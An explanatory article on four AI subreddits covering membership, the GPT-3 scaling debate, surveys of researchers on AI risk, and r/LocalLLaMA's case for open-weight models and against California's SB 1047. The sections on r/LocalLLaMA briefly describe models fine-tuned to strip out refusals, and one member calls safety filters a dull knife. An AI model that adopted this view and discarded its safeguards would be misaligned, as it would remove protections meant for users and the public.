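# r/MachineLearning, r/mlscaling, r/LocalLLaMA and r/singularity: how four Reddit communities discuss AI

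## What the four subreddits are for and how large they are

r/MachineLearning, r/mlscaling, r/LocalLLaMA and r/singularity are four forums about artificial intelligence on Reddit, an American discussion website founded in 2005. r/MachineLearning is for research. r/mlscaling is for work on very large models, r/LocalLLaMA for models that people run on their own machines, and r/singularity for the singularity, a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes civilization radically. The oldest of the four dates from 2008 and the youngest from 2023. The largest has millions of members, and the smallest had fewer than 12,000 in late 2024.

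### How a subreddit works

Reddit consists of forums, called subreddits, that its users set up and run. Each has its own topic and a name that starts with "r/". About 138,000 were active in 2018. Anyone can read most of them without an account. To write in them, people register for free with an email address, and most use invented names.

A registered user can post a link, text, a picture or a video. Other users comment underneath, reply to each other's comments, and vote each post and comment up or down. The votes largely decide what people see, because Reddit's software ranks posts by their age, the ratio of up to down votes and the total number of votes. A new post that people like climbs to the top of its subreddit and then sinks as it ages. A post that collects down votes early may never reach most readers.

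Joining a subreddit (or subscribing, the older word) takes one click and adds its top posts to the member's personal front page. Members don't have to post, comment or vote, and in most subreddits people can do all three without joining.

Moderators also shape a forum. They are unpaid volunteers. The person who creates a subreddit becomes its first moderator and can appoint more. Moderators write the forum's rules, remove posts that break them and ban users. In 2020, about 233 million posts were removed across Reddit, some 6% of the total. Nearly all were removed as spam, more than half of them by software. Reddit's employees enforce a few site-wide rules but mostly leave topic and tone to the moderators, so two subreddits on nearly the same subject can read very differently.

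### Four starting points

r/singularity is the oldest of the four. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, compiled creation dates and post counts for 39 subreddits as groundwork for a study of how Reddit users write about AI, and they date r/singularity to 28 January 2008. (r/AGI, a forum for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, dates from the same day.) The forum's short description, as reproduced in The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, a page in a directory of online communities, covers "everything pertaining to the technological singularity and related topics", with AI and human enhancement as the examples. That is a very wide brief. It lets in research results, company news, stock prices and jokes, and the labels that users attach to their posts reflect this. The Hive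 Index counted 67 recent posts under the five most common labels. "AI" came first with 31, but "Meme" and "Shitposting" together had 20. The subreddit gets more than that in a day, so the count can only be a small sample, though it does give an idea of the mixture.

r/MachineLearning followed on 29 July 2009, and its moderators drew the boundary much more tightly. Their notice at the top of the forum, which The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning* reproduces, is mostly a list of other places to go. Beginners should use r/mlquestions or r/learnmachinelearning, people who want career advice r/cscareerquestions, and people looking for datasets r/datasets. Anyone who wants to talk about AGI should go to r/singularity. So the moderators of the research forum treat AGI as a separate topic with a home elsewhere, on a par with job hunting. The notice gives no reason. It could express doubt that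 AGI is a serious subject, or just a wish to keep a busy forum readable, and one line of directions cannot settle which.

The remaining posts are sorted by labels in square brackets at the start of each title. According to AI Expert Network's *r/MachineLearning*, the four main labels are [R] for research, usually a paper, [D] for discussion, [P] for a project the poster built, and [N] for news. Posters choose the labels themselves, not always well. A copy of the front page of Reddit's *r/MachineLearning* from about June 2025 includes a post marked [R] in which a user, inspired by a blog's list of ten lessons, asks whether most of AI is "just data cleaning and not fancy models". Next to it is a post marked [D] in which a user complains about people who pick up pseudoscience about AI from social media and then look down on researchers.

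Prominent researchers have also taken questions from the public on the forum, in sessions known as AMAs ("ask me anything"). The sidebar next to Rybolos's *ruDALL-E model is open-source*, a thread archived in January 2022, lists them. Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, each held one in 2014. OpenAI's research team held one in January 2016, a month after the company's founding, and DeepMind's AlphaGo team did so in October 2017. The last session listed is from July 2019. The list is good evidence that leading researchers once considered the forum worth their time, but weaker evidence of who reads it now.

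r/mlscaling came eleven years after r/MachineLearning and was one person's project. Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous writer, known for long essays on AI and statistics, who had argued earlier in 2020 for taking scaling seriously. Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), more training data and more computing power. The list of posts in LessWrong's *Scaling Laws*, a topic page on a forum about rationality and AI, dates Gwern's announcement of the new subreddit to 30 October 2020. It drew no comments there.

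Gwern's own site carries the forum's description, under the title *ML Scaling Subreddit*. The subject is AI research "involving big numbers", such as billions of parameters, millions of data points and petaflops of computing. The example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released a few months before. Most research happens at a much smaller scale, and the description compares the work this subreddit covers to "high energy physics". Important experiments in particle physics need an accelerator, a large budget and a consortium to share it, and Gwern expected the same of research on the largest models. The listed topics therefore include technical questions, such as why these models work, but also "Who will pay & how?" and what the global consequences will be. Budgets and geopolitics are on topic as long as they bear on large models. In November 2024, for example, a user posted a US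 congressional commission's recommendation of a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

The tagline is "more is different", physicist Philip Anderson's phrase for how large systems behave in ways their parts do not. The forum seems to have stayed fairly serious, as a member pointed out in the same month that it had a "Meme" label with no posts under it.

r/LocalLLaMA is the youngest, created on 10 March 2023. Its name comes from LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released two weeks earlier. Most people use language models through a company's service, as with ChatGPT, and the model itself stays on the company's computers. LLaMA was different in that people outside Meta could get hold of its trained parameters and run it on hardware of their own. A model that anyone can download in this way is an open-weight model, whether or not its training data and code are public; one that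 people can use only through its developer's service is a closed model. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied the subreddit in detail and found that it had long outgrown its name. They describe a "general-purpose hub" for every open-weight model that people can run locally, with casual users, hobbyists and industry practitioners all taking part. Of the four forums it is the only one whose members come together around something they do, as opposed to something they read about.

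### Members and posts

The size of a subreddit has been harder to determine since September 2025, when Reddit stopped showing member counts on subreddit pages. It replaced them with counts of visitors and contributions, saying that subscriber counts were "often a measure of a subreddit's age and not current activity" (Tubefilter, 2025). Later member counts come from third parties. These counts may soon stop, because Reddit announced in September 2026 that it would close the public interface that outside programs use to read its data.

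The Hive Index lists about 4.0 million members for r/singularity and 3.1 million for r/MachineLearning, with monthly figures running to November 2026. A copy of Reddit's */r/mlscaling* from the end of November 2024 shows 11,583 subscribers. Secondary pages disagree about the size of r/LocalLLaMA. TokenFeed, a site for short AI news items, reported that the subreddit had passed 500,000 members; the item is undated but was online by April 2026. Lee and colleagues report that it was among the largest 1% of all subreddits on 28 April 2025.

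The post counts below come from Pessianzadeh and colleagues. Their table leaves out r/mlscaling, so its daily rate is based on the nine latest posts on the 2024 copy of the subreddit's page.

| Subreddit | Created | Members | Posts, 30 Nov 2022 to 30 June 2025 | Posts per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r/singularity | 28 January 2008 | about 4.0 million (November 2026) | 77,729 | 82 |
| r/MachineLearning | 29 July 2009 | about 3.1 million (November 2026) | 82,513 | 87 |
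| r/mlscaling | 30 October 2020 (announced) | 11,583 (November 2024) | no figure | about 1 |
| r/LocalLLaMA | 10 March 2023 | over 500,000 (by April 2026) | 70,812 | 84 |

The number of posts a forum receives has little to do with its membership. r/LocalLLaMA has perhaps a sixth of r/MachineLearning's members and an eighth of r/singularity's, yet, counting from the day it opened, it received practically the same number of posts a day as each of them. It is by far the busiest of the three big forums per member. The counts include posts that users later deleted or moderators removed, so readers of a strictly moderated forum like r/MachineLearning probably saw noticeably fewer than 87 new posts a day.

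The order of size is also recent. The yearly gains listed by the Hive Index add up to about 1.5 million members for r/MachineLearning at the end of 2020 and fewer than 90,000 for r/singularity. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By the end of 2023 r/singularity had about 1.7 million members, and in 2024 it overtook r/MachineLearning. The great majority of r/singularity's members therefore joined when the forum was already fifteen years old and AI was front-page news. Growth at both forums has since slowed.

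Pessianzadeh and colleagues also counted how many posts in each forum concerned generative AI. By their filter, the share was 30% in r/LocalLLaMA, 12% in r/singularity and 7% in r/MachineLearning. These shares are a poor way to compare the forums, because the filter was meant to collect text for analysis and kept only posts with some text in the body and at least one term from a list of keywords. It dropped pictures and bare links, even a link to a news story about ChatGPT. In r/technology, where people mostly post links, it kept 13 of 128,322 posts. The keywords also included "LLaMA", which can only have raised the share for r/LocalLLaMA. The low figure for r/MachineLearning may partly reflect posts about research on other kinds of machine learning.

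### Commenters and voters

A subreddit's member count includes everyone who has joined and not left, but far fewer people take part. Lee and colleagues found that 61,408 different people wrote 731,615 comments on r/LocalLLaMA between its opening and the end of January 2025. That is about one in eight of its half a million members, though the two figures come from different dates and the true share at the time was probably higher. Most people who comment do so rarely. In the study's sample of busy threads, 5,647 people wrote 14,813 comments; the median person wrote one, and a small group wrote much of the total.

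Many readers are not regular members. Social Media Today noted in 2026 that most social platforms have about twice as many weekly or monthly users as daily ones, while Reddit has closer to four times as many. Many people seem to come with a question and leave once they find an answer.

Votes are also an unreliable measure of what a forum's members think. On the 2024 copy of the r/mlscaling page, the most popular post had a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 40, in a forum of 11,583 subscribers. Its author argued that OpenAI had tuned GPT-4o to please human raters while its results on tests of knowledge got worse, and described the post as speculation. The score doesn't show that r/mlscaling as a whole thinks GPT-4o is getting worse. It shows that a few dozen people who saw the post liked it, perhaps because they agreed, or perhaps because they liked its detailed argument or found its rudeness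 funny. Scores on the larger forums run into the thousands, which makes them less subject to chance, but they still come only from people who saw the post and cared enough to vote. Votes also determine visibility, so more readers see views that are already popular, and the top of the page will tend to overstate how far members agree.

A popular thread is evidence that a view was welcome in that forum at that time, and the evidence is stronger when similar threads do well for months. Comments also help, because people give reasons in them. Systematic studies are better evidence than a few threads, but they have limits too. Pessianzadeh and colleagues had five people read each of 2,690 posts and decide whether it expressed trust or distrust in generative AI. They discarded the 17% on which no three readers agreed. Agreement on the remaining posts was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where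 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 39% of those posts were labeled by a three-to-two vote. The researchers add that Reddit's users are younger and keener on technology than the general population, so findings about these forums do not carry over to the public.

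## r/MachineLearning and r/mlscaling on scale, hype and AI risk

The clearest disagreement between r/MachineLearning and r/mlscaling is over OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published on 28 May 2020. GPT-3 was a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. A thread titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" soon appeared on r/MachineLearning. Gwern thought the paper ought to change the direction of the whole field, and opened r/mlscaling five months later.

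GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in GPT-2, released in 2019, but otherwise differed little from it. Like GPT-2, it was a transformer (the type of neural network behind nearly all language models), and OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text taken mostly from the internet.

### "A disappointing paper"

The thread takes its title from an essay by nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who worked on language technology and was disappointed by GPT-3 despite having been an enthusiastic user of GPT-2. In nostalgebraist's view, GPT-2 had mattered because it showed how much a transformer improves when it is simply made much bigger, which people didn't know at the time. By 2020 everyone knew this, and other groups had already published models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. Nostalgebraist therefore saw GPT-3 as "another big jump in the number", and less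 of an advance than its name implied.

OpenAI's paper focused mainly on few-shot learning, in which the user gives the model a few solved examples (France, Paris; Spain, Madrid) followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern without further training. nostalgebraist looked for evidence that the model really learned from the examples and found little. In one graph, results on a set of language tests improved when the model got one example instead of none, but further examples made little difference. For arithmetic, OpenAI supplied 50 solved sums before asking for the answer to another, and nostalgebraist could not see what the fiftieth added. nostalgebraist argued that the model would hardly need examples if it had learned ordinary addition from its training text. Working out any system of rules from examples would be a remarkable kind of general reasoning, but the way to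 test for that was with invented arithmetic, in which the plus sign means something else.

The most interesting experiment got the least attention. OpenAI gave the model made-up words with definitions and asked for sentences using them, a task that had been difficult for earlier models. OpenAI reported only that the model succeeded in all six tries, although it measured about 40 other tasks in detail.

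These are the kind of complaints a referee would make. They assume that a paper should report something new, separate the possible causes of a result, and test enough cases to rule out luck. They also assume that readers should be able to check a company's claims, but very few people outside OpenAI could afford to repeat the training. *GPT-3 paper review*, a post on the forum of the deep learning course fast.ai, complains that the long paper never explains how OpenAI split such a large model across its machines.

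nostalgebraist had a further motive, which was to stop hype (claims that go beyond the evidence) before it started. People would hear "GPT-3" and expect as big a step as GPT-2 had been. One commenter on LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, found this kind of "hype management" annoying, since it judges a paper by what other people might wrongly think of it. nostalgebraist replied that the aim was only "fewer false beliefs", and that few-shot learning was the point on which people were likely to be too impressed.

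### Gwern's case for scale

Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, also from 2020, is not a point-by-point reply. It treats GPT-3 less as an invention than as a measurement. OpenAI had found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as the computing used in training grows. For the GPT-3 family the curve was roughly

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

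where C is the amount of computing in petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second). GPT-3 took about 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. Every tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by about a tenth, so a model with a thousand times more would reach about 1.24. Gwern had expected the curve to start flattening at around 100 billion parameters. At 175 billion there was still no sign of it.

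A tenth is a small improvement for ten times the computing, and the argument depends on what a model learns from such small improvements. Gwern explains this by following a model through its training, using numbers he offers only as illustrations. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits of information to pin down each character. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning spelling and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. People manage about 0.7. A good model is still worse than a person at keeping track of who is dead, what a freezer does to ice cream, or who is deceiving whom, but these abilities hardly affect the average. A model that always matches "Janelle" with "she" beats one that picks pronouns at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. Much of what people would call understanding therefore comes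 with the last small improvements.

Gwern argues that a larger network learns the rule behind the text, instead of just memorizing more of it, because memorizing is more efficient only at first. A network can store thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But with enough different sums in the training text, storing them all takes too much space, and the method becomes the most efficient way to predict the next one. He thinks few-shot learning arose in the same way. Nobody designed GPT-3 to pick up tasks from examples, but text from the internet is so varied that this skill helped with prediction.

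This leads him to the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple neural networks will develop ever more general abilities if they get enough data and computing power. He admits that the theoretical argument had always seemed to him "too much like a magic trick", because it implies that a perfect predictor must be intelligent but doesn't show that anyone could afford to build one. The training might have needed more text than exists. GPT-3 persuaded him because it worked and cost only around $5 million, which is a lot for a machine learning experiment but very little for a physics one. He could not say which abilities the next drop in loss would bring, and knew of nobody who could.

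nostalgebraist accepted the smooth loss curve. The real dispute was whether useful abilities follow it, and in the LessWrong comments nostalgebraist argued from OpenAI's own graphs that many don't. On several reading and common-sense tests, few-shot results had nearly levelled off by 175 billion parameters, well below what smaller models achieved after fine-tuning (further training on the task itself). On others the line jumped about too much to show a trend. A commenter called dxu saw sudden improvement in the same graphs. Arithmetic, for example, stayed near the bottom up to 6.7 billion parameters and then rose quickly, so a flat line might only mean that the model was still too small. With one model at each size the graphs could not settle this. A later comment reported that somebody had closed half the gap on one of the "flat" tests just by wording the prompt better, which suggests that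 some of the scores had measured OpenAI's prompts as much as the model.

### How the predictions turned out

For the GPT-3 paper's second anniversary, Gwern posted a review on r/mlscaling, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022). He wrote that the consensus in 2020 had been that training a model over 100 times larger for "moderate score increases" was absurd, and that the same field now called the results too obvious to be interesting. "Consensus" is probably too strong, since nostalgebraist's criticism drew many downvotes on LessWrong and the paper won a best-paper award within the year. But the mood had changed, and by 2022 Google, DeepMind and Facebook were all training very large models.

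The review also included predictions for the following two years, to which Gwern has since added notes, some dated 2025. Several predictions held up well. He expected someone to tackle music generation, and the companies Suno and Udio did. He expected neural networks to start replacing older methods on tables of data, where those methods had lasted longest, and calls this "largely true". He also predicted that "parameter scaling halts", which may surprise readers who think of him as an advocate of ever-larger models. DeepMind had just shown that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and that the same computing power would achieve more with a smaller model and more text. Gwern concluded that Google's PaLM would remain about the largest model that uses all its parameters on every word. By 2025 the leading designs used only some of their parameters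 at a time.

Gwern's other predictions are still open or went wrong. He thought size alone would make image models resistant to pictures altered to fool them, and notes that researchers dropped the question before anyone answered it. He also predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and he calls this "the most important wrong prediction". ChatGPT came out six months later, and its popularity frightened the same companies into releasing theirs. Gwern doesn't feel bad about this miss, because nobody, including OpenAI, foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. That is fair, but he had made a similar mistake in 2020, when he thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would set off an "arms race". Both times he was more or less right about the technology but underestimated how eagerly companies would pursue it.

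Gwern is grading his own predictions here, and many have no number attached, so they are easy to read generously. nostalgebraist is stricter in reviewing the 2020 essay, standing by most of its criticism of the paper, including the doubts about few-shot learning, but withdrawing the line that this was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable. nostalgebraist had also treated the idea that big transformers behave like small ones as settled when it was not. The largest mistake was to assume that OpenAI could not seriously expect people to use a model by typing instructions and examples into it, much as hundreds of millions of people now do. OpenAI did expect that, and nostalgebraist was "blindsided" when it opened GPT-3 to outside users a few weeks later.

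So Gwern was right about what mattered most, even if all the criticisms of the paper were correct. A referee would ask whether the paper proved its claims, but Gwern was asking what would happen if the trend continued. The method's age didn't matter for that question. If anything it helped, because an old method that still improved with size probably had a lot of room left.

The broad version of the scaling hypothesis, that more computing produces more ability, has become the working assumption of the whole industry. The later record gives much less support to the claim that a bigger network and more web text are enough. The scaling curves describe how well a model predicts a given body of text, and a model can get better at predicting the web without getting much better at, say, research mathematics, which is a tiny part of the web. nostalgebraist had made a similar point about the benchmarks.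 Developers have therefore put more and more effort into selecting and writing training data for the skills they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, and they let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Much of the progress of 2025 and 2026 came from these methods, and some small recent models are far more capable than the largest models of a few years earlier, though no public figures divide the gains between size and everything else. Gwern foresaw part of this. In 2022 he listed fine-tuning and "inner-monologue techniques" (written-out reasoning) among the sources of "really striking gains", and in 2025 he noted that the end was still not in sight. The new methods also need enormous amounts of computing, so people on r/mlscaling can reasonably count them as scaling, but they took a good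 deal of invention too, which researchers had wanted to see all along.

### AI risk

In his essay, Gwern also wrote that most researchers had failed to foresee GPT-3, and that he knew of few who had admitted it or would predict what a model ten times larger could do. He concluded that these researchers' reassurances about AI risk (the danger of large-scale harm from AI, up to human extinction) were "meaningless", because they would say the same things in public whether the scaling hypothesis was true or false.

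This is sound as a point about evidence. A statement should change a listener's mind only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose that researchers would reassure the public with 90% probability whether AI were safe or dangerous. Hearing the reassurance should then leave the listener's odds unchanged. The same goes for a warning from someone who would predict extinction whatever the evidence. A worthless reassurance is not evidence of danger either, so the argument only removes one reason for calm.

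Gwern's reason for alarm comes in an appendix on agency, the pursuit of goals. He argues against the hope that a model that only predicts text will remain a tool. A model trained on human writing, he says, learns to imitate people who make plans and carry them out, and once it is connected to a robot or a web browser, the imitation has real effects. He thinks removing such text from the training data might not help, because treating a system as if it wanted something is a useful shortcut for predicting many things, even rivers. He offers no solution. The appendix is much more speculative than the part about curves, and he says himself that nobody can tell how much data, or what kind, would bring out such behaviour.

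Many researchers did commit themselves to forecasts when asked, which is the best reply to the charge against them. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander describes a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would fold laundry or write high school essays, and whether it would kill everyone. Some of their answers turned out wrong. In a second round in mid-2022, experts thought that a passable high school history essay was still years away, and ChatGPT could write one within months. Gwern was right that researchers forecast language models badly, but they did make forecasts that could fail.

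Researchers did not all offer reassurance, either. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median respondent in the second round put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%, and that 69% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. These numbers are rough. Respondents who were asked a narrower question, about extinction because humans fail to control AI, gave a median of 10%, although the narrower event cannot be more likely. Even so, a median of 5% suggests that researchers were not only trying to calm the public.

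Some of its most prominent members then spoke up under their own names. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both taken questions on r/MachineLearning in 2014. Others rejected the statement at once. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey said that there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one", and that most of the risk came from people believing the hype. University College London later surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, and Karanam sums up the result in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as "our survey suggests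 not". Researchers plainly disagree about extinction, so it is hard to argue that they all repeat the same line.

None of this shows what people on r/MachineLearning think about extinction risk. Many of them are not researchers, and no published study appears to have measured their views. The forum also tends to send talk of AGI to r/singularity, which probably keeps some of the argument off r/MachineLearning. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) covers 33,912 comments about AI from 388 subreddits, posted up to nine days after the extinction statement. Of these, 6,797 came from r/singularity, and r/MachineLearning was not among the ten largest sources. The study also sorted comments only into positive, neutral and negative, and a negative comment about AI may have nothing to do with extinction.

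Most of the evidence about r/mlscaling's views on AI risk comes from its founder, Gwern, who takes the danger seriously. The forum's description has invited discussion of global consequences from the start, but people can follow research on large models without sharing Gwern's fears.

Extinction does not seem to be the usual worry across Reddit. Pessianzadeh and colleagues used language models to label the reasons for trust and distrust in about 230,000 posts from their 39 subreddits. Unreliability came up more than five times as often as malevolence, the label closest to a fear of hostile AI, though the models were much worse at recognizing malevolence. *What Does Reddit Actually Talk About When It Discusses AI Safety?*, an informal analysis of posts from early 2026, started from a similar observation. Its author kept finding threads about lost jobs, European regulation and complaints about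 GPT-4o where safety researchers might have expected a debate about losing control.

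## r/LocalLLaMA and the case for open models

People on r/LocalLLaMA seem to worry less about hostile AI than about who controls AI. In the threads that Lee and colleagues studied, regulation came up about four times as often as risk (85 labels against 20), and critics of regulation expected it to leave the technology in the hands of a few large companies. Running a model on their own computers lets people keep some of that control. Local models also have more ordinary advantages, and some real drawbacks.

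### How the study worked

Lee and colleagues started with nearly everything on the forum from its opening to 30 January 2025. After removing bots, one-word replies and deleted material, they had 52,518 posts and over 700,000 comments. They used software to sort the posts into 56 topics by similarity of text, and kept 23 topics relevant to their questions. From these, they selected the posts with the most comments and dropped those that were only about closed models or particular hardware. That left 55 posts on openness and the reasons for using local models, and 79 on how members build things together. One researcher labeled the comments by theme and discussed the labels with the rest of the team.

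The paper gives two sizes for this sample without explanation: 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place, and 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another. The labels counted in the appendix add up to about 2,300, so the smaller comment count may include only labeled comments and the larger one every comment in the threads, though that would not explain the difference of ten posts.

The researchers' choice of threads matters more, because threads with hundreds of comments often involve disagreement, and the sample includes only 12 of the 1,781 posts in the open-source AI topic. It is useful for finding which arguments people make, but it can't show how common any of them is. The sample also ends ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivaled the best closed ones, so it leaves out all later discussion.

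### What counts as open

In ordinary software, "open source" has a fairly exact meaning: anyone may read the code, change it and pass it on. The term doesn't fit language models well, because what most people want is the weights (also called parameters), which come from a training process that needs data, code and a great deal of computing.

Lee and colleagues call members who hold to a strict meaning "purists", though the purists disagree about what that meaning is. Some want everything needed to rebuild the model, including the training data. One of them, a researcher, was sick of hearing the term when "not a single paper since transformers" could be replicated. Critics applied much the same standard to the GPT-3 paper. Other purists go by the wording of the old software licenses, which required programmers to let people substitute their own icons in a program, but not to let them rebuild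 the original ones. If weights are like icons, the code that runs a model can be open source even when the weights are unavailable.

Pragmatists care about what they can do with a release. Hardly anyone could afford to retrain a large model, so one member called the source of a language model "economically useless" and the weights far more valuable. Meta's licenses restrict commercial use only at a scale that a typical business will never reach. Pragmatists also worry that too much complaining could discourage companies from releasing anything.

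Almost no well-known model qualifies as open by the replication standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Fully open models exist, including one that a Swiss consortium trained on public supercomputers, but most of the models that made r/LocalLLaMA popular are not fully open.

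The pragmatists are right about what most users need, but the purists have a point about trust. Without the training data, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model did well on a test because its developer had trained it on the questions. Members already suspect developers of picking flattering tests, and they like to report when a model with excellent scores fails on their own tasks.

### Why people run models at home

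Privacy is the simplest reason, because a model on someone's own computer doesn't have to send data to anyone. One member quoted by Lee and colleagues uses a local model in therapy, where patients' words must stay private. Another found using a local model easier than arranging the contract that American health privacy law requires before an outside company may handle patient data.

People who build on a model also want it to stay the same, and a downloaded model does. A company can change the model behind its service at any time, and an early ChatGPT user complained that updates had broken their workflows "countless times".

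Closed models refuse some requests, and many members find this patronizing. One compared a model with safety filters to "a dull knife that can't cut". People use "uncensored" models, fine-tuned to stop refusing, for horror stories and erotic role-play. Most comments on role-play defended it, some as a better alternative to pornography. However, one person used to role-playing with humans said that knowing the partner was a language model "breaks the magic".

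Tinkering got more labels than privacy and censorship combined. One member uses a local model to reorder their news feed by interest every morning. The task isn't urgent, but people try more things when another run costs only electricity.

How much money they save depends on what they count. One member had processed 8 billion tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write) and put the electricity at $20, against $400 from the cheapest online service. In dollars per million tokens:

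- at home: 20 ÷ 8,000 = $0.0025
- online: 400 ÷ 8,000 = $0.05

So the home computer was twenty times cheaper, not counting its purchase price. Another member included that price and calculated that an Apple laptop with an M4 chip, running a small model at full capacity day and night, would take six years to make up its price in savings over OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Both estimates could be right. The $20 job was a large batch, and a graphics card is much faster when it processes many texts at once than when it runs a chat for one user. At those prices the saving is $0.0475 per million tokens, so a card costing, say, $1,500 would pay for itself after about 32 billion tokens, or four jobs of the same size. Very few people have that much work, and for ordinary chatting the hardware probably never pays for itself.

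People can also get the lower price without owning any hardware. Anyone may run an open-weight model, so online services compete to sell access to it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of hacking tasks that Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro both solved every time. Each task cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro. But customers of an online service give up their privacy again, so low prices are a better argument for releasing weights than for running them at home.

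Local models are also a nuisance to install. One member asked why it couldn't be as easy as installing Firefox, and gave up when the instructions said to open a terminal. A Finnish speaker knew of only one open-weight model that was good at Finnish, and it had over 300 billion parameters. Some members therefore use a local model for sensitive material and ChatGPT for quick answers. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

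### What volunteers can and can't build

Much of the work on r/LocalLLaMA goes into improving models that others have trained. A common improvement is quantization, or storing a model's parameters at lower precision so it fits on cheaper hardware. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits it needs 35, which an expensive laptop can hold. In *LLMs on personal devices*, Willison describes running a model of this size, Meta's Llama 3.3 from December 2024, on a laptop and rates it as "GPT-4 class".

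The best example of cooperation in the study by Lee and colleagues is WizardVicunaLM. A member posted this fine-tuned model and a new training method, but didn't have the computing power to make larger versions. Commenters soon asked for other sizes. With nobody in charge, several members trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on their own machines, then quantized and shared them. Similarly, when updates to llama.cpp (a popular program for running models) kept causing problems, an experienced member made a more stable version called KoboldCpp.

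Members also test each other's work and whatever companies release. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in 2023 that he pretty much trusted only two evaluations of language models, one of which was the comments on r/LocalLLaMA.

Training a large model from scratch takes far more computing power than hobbyists have. One member offered four good graphics cards to any serious attempt at an open equivalent of GPT-3.5. Four such cards manage less than one petaflop/s, and GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so training it on them would have taken over ten years. The hobby therefore depends on companies giving their models away. Members know this and discuss the companies' motives at length. Meta, for example, got llama.cpp and many other tools for free. Most of those quoted see this as a fair exchange, but it lasts only as long as it suits the companies.

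### The dispute over SB 1047

According to Lee and colleagues, members in the sample thought open-weight models added little to the danger of misuse. One pointed out that scammers existed before language models and would carry on without them. Others expected a ban to push models off trusted sites like Hugging Face, the main library of downloadable models, and into anonymous file-sharing, where downloads are less safe. Some thought companies were releasing weights partly to get ahead of the law, because "enforcement becomes pointless" once copies are widespread.

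The paper's counts only weakly support its claim that members saw little risk. The appendix lists 14 labels for high perceived risk and 14 for low. The example of high perceived risk is about companion apps that isolate their users and collect data, so the two groups may have been talking about different dangers.

Members were thinking of SB 1047, a California bill. They objected to its requirement for a "kill switch", which nobody who publishes weights could provide. They also suspected that talk of safety was a cover for regulatory capture, in which companies use regulation to keep out competitors.

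The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), was narrower than these complaints suggest. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version counted as a new model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, far beyond anything the WizardVicunaLM volunteers could have spent. Developers above these limits had to:

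- publish a safety plan and be able to shut the model down;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage;
- withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

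A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

The shutdown rule applied only to copies "controlled by a developer", so a copy on a member's own computer was exempt. Legislators had amended the bill, and some of the complaints may refer to earlier drafts. Members still had reason to think that the bill would discourage open releases, because a developer's tests had to allow for what other people might later do to the model, including removing its safeguards. That was a much bigger problem for developers who published the weights than for those who kept them private, and cautious lawyers might well have advised against publishing.

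The suspicion of regulatory capture has weaker support. SB 1047's main duties fell on the richest developers, and *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary of a later act, reports that the bill failed "amidst industry opposition".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might turn out "equally or even more dangerous". He wasn't trying to protect open models, which the message doesn't mention. A law written to meet his objection could reach models that people run at home, which ought to worry r/LocalLLaMA more than the bill did. But Newsom also wanted the rules to depend on where a system is used and for what, which would leave most hobbyists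 alone. Lee and colleagues recommend something similar.

A year later Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53. As Wilson Sonsini explains, it requires large developers to disclose how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks, and most of it took effect in January 2026.

### The case against release

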